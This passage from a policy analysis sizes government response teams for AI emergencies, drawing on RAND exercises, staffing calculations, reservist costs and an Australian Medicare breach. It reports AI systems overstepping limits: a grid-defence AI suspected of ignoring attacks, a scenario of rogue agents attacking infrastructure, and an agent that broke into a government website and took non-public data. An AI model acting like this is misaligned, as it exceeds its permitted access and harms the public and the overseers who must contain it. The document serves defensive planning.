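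For each of seven crises, O'Brien and colleagues list which of eight kinds of specialist the government would want. People who test and probe models are on all seven lists, and people who research the safety of AI systems are on six. A planner could therefore build one core team that would be useful in very different emergencies, though two emergencies at once would need the same people.

In a longer version of the infrastructure crisis, power-grid operators suspect that the AI system defending their network is ignoring certain attacks, but they can't prove it. O'Brien and colleagues note that shutting such a model down immediately could disrupt essential services. A requirement for this kind of emergency would therefore have to include both people to examine the AI system and a way to run the grid safely without it.

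### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND tested a more extreme emergency in a companion to its Viral Uplift exercise. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four two-hour runs in the same format, starting in spring 2025. In the first half, a huge cyber attack hits robots, driverless vehicles, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents caused the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

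The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for a wider conflict if China had attacked, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if an AI agent had acted alone. They thought it would be very difficult to do both, so the country could commit itself to a harmful response if it identified the cause wrongly or too late. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

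From these discussions, Smith and colleagues drew up seven capabilities. Three were meant to limit the harm: shutting down selected machines with the help of their manufacturers, restoring essential services from backups, and striking back at the agent. A fourth was rapid analysis of AI models and cyber attacks. The others were communications that work when ordinary networks cannot be trusted, ways to deter hostile states from taking advantage, and a private channel to China. They also proposed five playbooks, including one for informing the public. Participants who discussed informing the public disagreed about whether to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines, since people might also destroy equipment the country needed to recover.

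Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were analysts. The exercise also assumed that the agents had already spread everywhere, which made existing capabilities look inadequate. Like Viral Uplift, it is weak evidence about how much capacity to buy. RAND has suggested repeating it with participants who can identify the attacker quickly. A budget office needs to know what that capability is worth, and comparing the two versions would show this.

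### Sizing a response team

Suppose, with invented figures, that an emergency needs 30 posts: four to receive and check reports, twelve to establish the cause, three to coordinate agencies, eight to help the affected organisations limit the damage, and three to inform the public.

A week has 168 hours, so covering one post day and night takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Leave, sickness and training raise that to about five. Thirty posts therefore need 150 people, and two such emergencies at once need 300. CNAS puts the cost of a federal AI specialist at about $342,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. At that rate, 150 people would cost $51 million a year and 300 people $103 million.

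The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Assumptions | People needed |
|---|---|
| 30 posts day and night, one emergency | 150 |
| Two emergencies at once | 300 |
| Two at once, with ten of the posts serving both | 250 |
| 15 posts instead of 30 | 75 |
| 10 posts day and night, 20 in office hours only | 74 |
| Two-week emergency, with 60-hour weeks and no leave | 84 |

The number of staff needed depends most on how many emergencies happen at once and how many posts need night cover. Planners could halve the total by limiting 20 of the 30 posts to office hours, whereas ignoring leave would lower it by only 16 per cent. The length of the emergency also matters, because people can work 60-hour weeks for a fortnight but not for six months.

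The number of incidents to expect at once is the hardest of these assumptions to set. War planners can debate which opponents might attack together, but AI accidents can happen without one. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging incidents to become normal as companies put AI agents into already complicated systems. Most would fall well short of a national catastrophe, with costs ranging from millions to billions of dollars.

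If Jackson is right, planners can treat emergencies as a flow, much like the queue of software flaws. The average number under way at any time is the number that start each year multiplied by their average length in years. The rates in the table are invented, and the number of 30-post teams shown is enough to meet demand at least 95 per cent of the time if incidents start independently.

| Emergencies a year | Length of each | Average under way | Teams needed | People |
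|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 month | 0.25 | 1 | 150 |
| 6 | 1 month | 0.5 | 2 | 300 |
| 12 | 1 month | 1 | 3 | 450 |
| 12 | 2 months | 2 | 5 | 750 |

Finishing each case in one month instead of two reduces the staff needed by 300, so faster access to a company's records could help more than a large recruitment drive. The assumption that cases arise independently is probably too optimistic, because one faulty model can run in thousands of places and its failures may all be discovered in the same week.

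### Permanent staff or reservists

A government has to hire emergency staff before the emergency begins. O'Brien and colleagues found that even the faster routes into US government service routinely take three to six months. A Secret-level security clearance typically takes several months, and the highest level can take more than a year.

Each of the three most promising hiring routes also has a legal drawback. One lets the government share the cost with a specialist's employer but excludes for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is. Another admits company staff but bars them from work that regular employees already do. The third is more flexible but has no way to share costs, so a specialist may have to take a large pay cut. Many AI experts in the United States are not citizens and cannot get a security clearance, and others own shares that would create a conflict of interest.

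O'Brien and colleagues propose a national reserve of experts who already have security clearances, train together and can start work within days. They prefer this to employing hundreds of specialists permanently, partly because federal pay limits would make them hard to recruit. They also argue that specialists keep up with the technology by staying at the leading companies, and might soon fall behind if they left for a government office.

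Using reservists could save a lot of money. Suppose the government needs 300 people for two emergencies and employs 60 permanently, enough to fill 12 posts day and night from the first hour. The other 240 are reservists who train for ten days a year. At CNAS's rate, spread over 220 working days, the permanent staff would cost $20.5 million and the training $3.7 million. The total in a quiet year would be $24 million, compared with $103 million for 300 permanent staff. Calling up every reservist for 60 working days would add about $22 million.

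However, O'Brien and colleagues accept that a company may refuse to lend its reservists in a crisis, when it needs them most. The same problem limits reserve teams for cyber attacks. If a third of the 240 reservists were unavailable, the government would have 220 people in total, enough for one emergency but not two. Recruiting 360 reservists instead would make up for this and add less than $2 million a year in training costs. The reserve would also have to draw on several companies, because a government investigating one developer's model could hardly rely on staff from that developer or its closest rival.

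The US government has little existing capacity for an AI emergency. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main federal body for testing AI models, had a budget of about $10 million for fiscal year 2025. CNAS proposed raising this to $59.2 million, with 100 staff. Even if all 100 of them dropped their normal work, they could fill only 20 posts day and night. The 2025 staff cuts at CISA, the civilian cyber agency, also left fewer federal cyber specialists to help. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (Federal News Network commentary, October 2026) called for the government to start rebuilding its expertise at once.

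The first recommendation in *Building AI Surge Capacity* is that every agency list the AI specialists it already has, with their skills and clearances. This is probably the cheapest of the recommendations, and it is the most urgent because nobody can calculate the capability gap without that list.

### The Medicare breach

A case in Australia shows the limits of adding responders. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent working on a task about medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

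| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
| To OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 |
| To staff reading the email | 11 September | 1.5 |
| To staff confirming the flaw | 15 September | 3.5 |
| To the Prime Minister's office learning of it | 19 September | 4 |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days. It found the breach only during a review of billions of past agent runs, then took four weeks to send a warning. Even if Australia had employed enough extra responders to halve its nine days, the Prime Minister's office would still have waited more than 87 days. Better monitoring of the website might have revealed the breach in June, but monitoring is a different capability from a response team.

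Australia's nine-day delay still matters, because an agent that was still active could have done a great deal of damage in that time. OpenAI had written to a public tip inbox that staff checked once a day. The hotline that Wasil and colleagues had recommended to the US government two years earlier would have saved a day and a half at very little cost. The rest of the delay arose partly because of the weekend and partly because technical staff had no quick way to reach the officials who coordinate a national response.

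Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three government systems besides the website were also potentially compromised. If so, one company's agents would have left investigators with four systems to examine at once.

### Duties to report

If developers cause most of the delay, a legal reporting deadline could help more than a larger team. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The act's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines by type of harm, including five days for a serious cyber security breach. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days for a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE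 Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

The table applies each deadline to the Medicare case, starting from 12 August, the date by which OpenAI had recorded the breach.

| Rule | Deadline | Report due | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 72 hours | 15 August | 26 |
| EU code of practice | 5 days | 17 August | 24 |
| California | 15 days | 27 August | 14 |

Any of these deadlines would have saved more time than Australia's whole response took. But this comparison overstates how much the laws would have helped. They require a report to the regulator in Brussels, California or New York, which would then have to pass the warning to Canberra. California's definition also mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a break-in that hurt nobody would probably not count. A government that wants to hear about such cases needs a broader definition and enough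 staff to read the extra reports.

No deadline of this kind would have shortened the first 54 days, because the deadline is counted from when the developer discovers the incident. To shorten that period, a government would have to require developers to monitor their agents and review the records promptly. Such a rule might do more for public safety than any of the three deadlines, though it would be harder to enforce.

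Australia has not yet chosen its own reporting rule. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines, covering misbehaving AI systems as well as cyber incidents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all the recommendations in November, but this did not create a duty to report. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

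### Whether existing teams are enough

A sceptic could read the Medicare case as proof that governments need no special AI responders. Services Australia's ordinary cyber security staff investigated the flaw, confirmed it within a few days of reading the email and worked on repairs. A website flaw is the same whether a person or an AI agent finds it. Existing agencies also have legal powers that a new team would lack. In 2024, for example, CISA ordered US civilian agencies to disconnect a vulnerable product within two days. Disaster managers already know how to run an operations centre, move supplies and speak to the public.

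The Australian review supports part of this argument. PM&C found the government's procedures well designed and tested for malicious cyber activity, and judged that basic cyber security remains essential. But it found they were not designed to identify and respond to a novel incident of this kind. Because officials were unsure whether the case was new, they did not consider its wider consequences early enough. Technical staff could repair the website, but somebody also had to ask what else the agent had done, whether other agents were doing the same, and what the government should demand from OpenAI.

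Answering those questions requires people who understand AI agents and evidence that only the developer holds. PM&C therefore recommends exchanging staff with AI companies and working with them on technical problems. It also wants the agencies that lead on other kinds of emergency to reconsider their plans, since AI could change how likely and severe those emergencies are.

The best answer to the sceptic is to have a small group of specialists join existing teams. O'Brien and colleagues expect their experts to work this way, alongside specialists in fields such as disease or cyber security. If existing agencies can fill 20 of the 30 posts, the government needs AI specialists for only ten posts, which takes 50 people for one emergency and 100 for two. At CNAS's rate, 50 specialists would cost about $17 million a year. This saves money only if existing teams are free to fill the other 20 posts,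 and an AI agent that attacks hospitals or power stations would keep the cyber and disaster teams busy as well.
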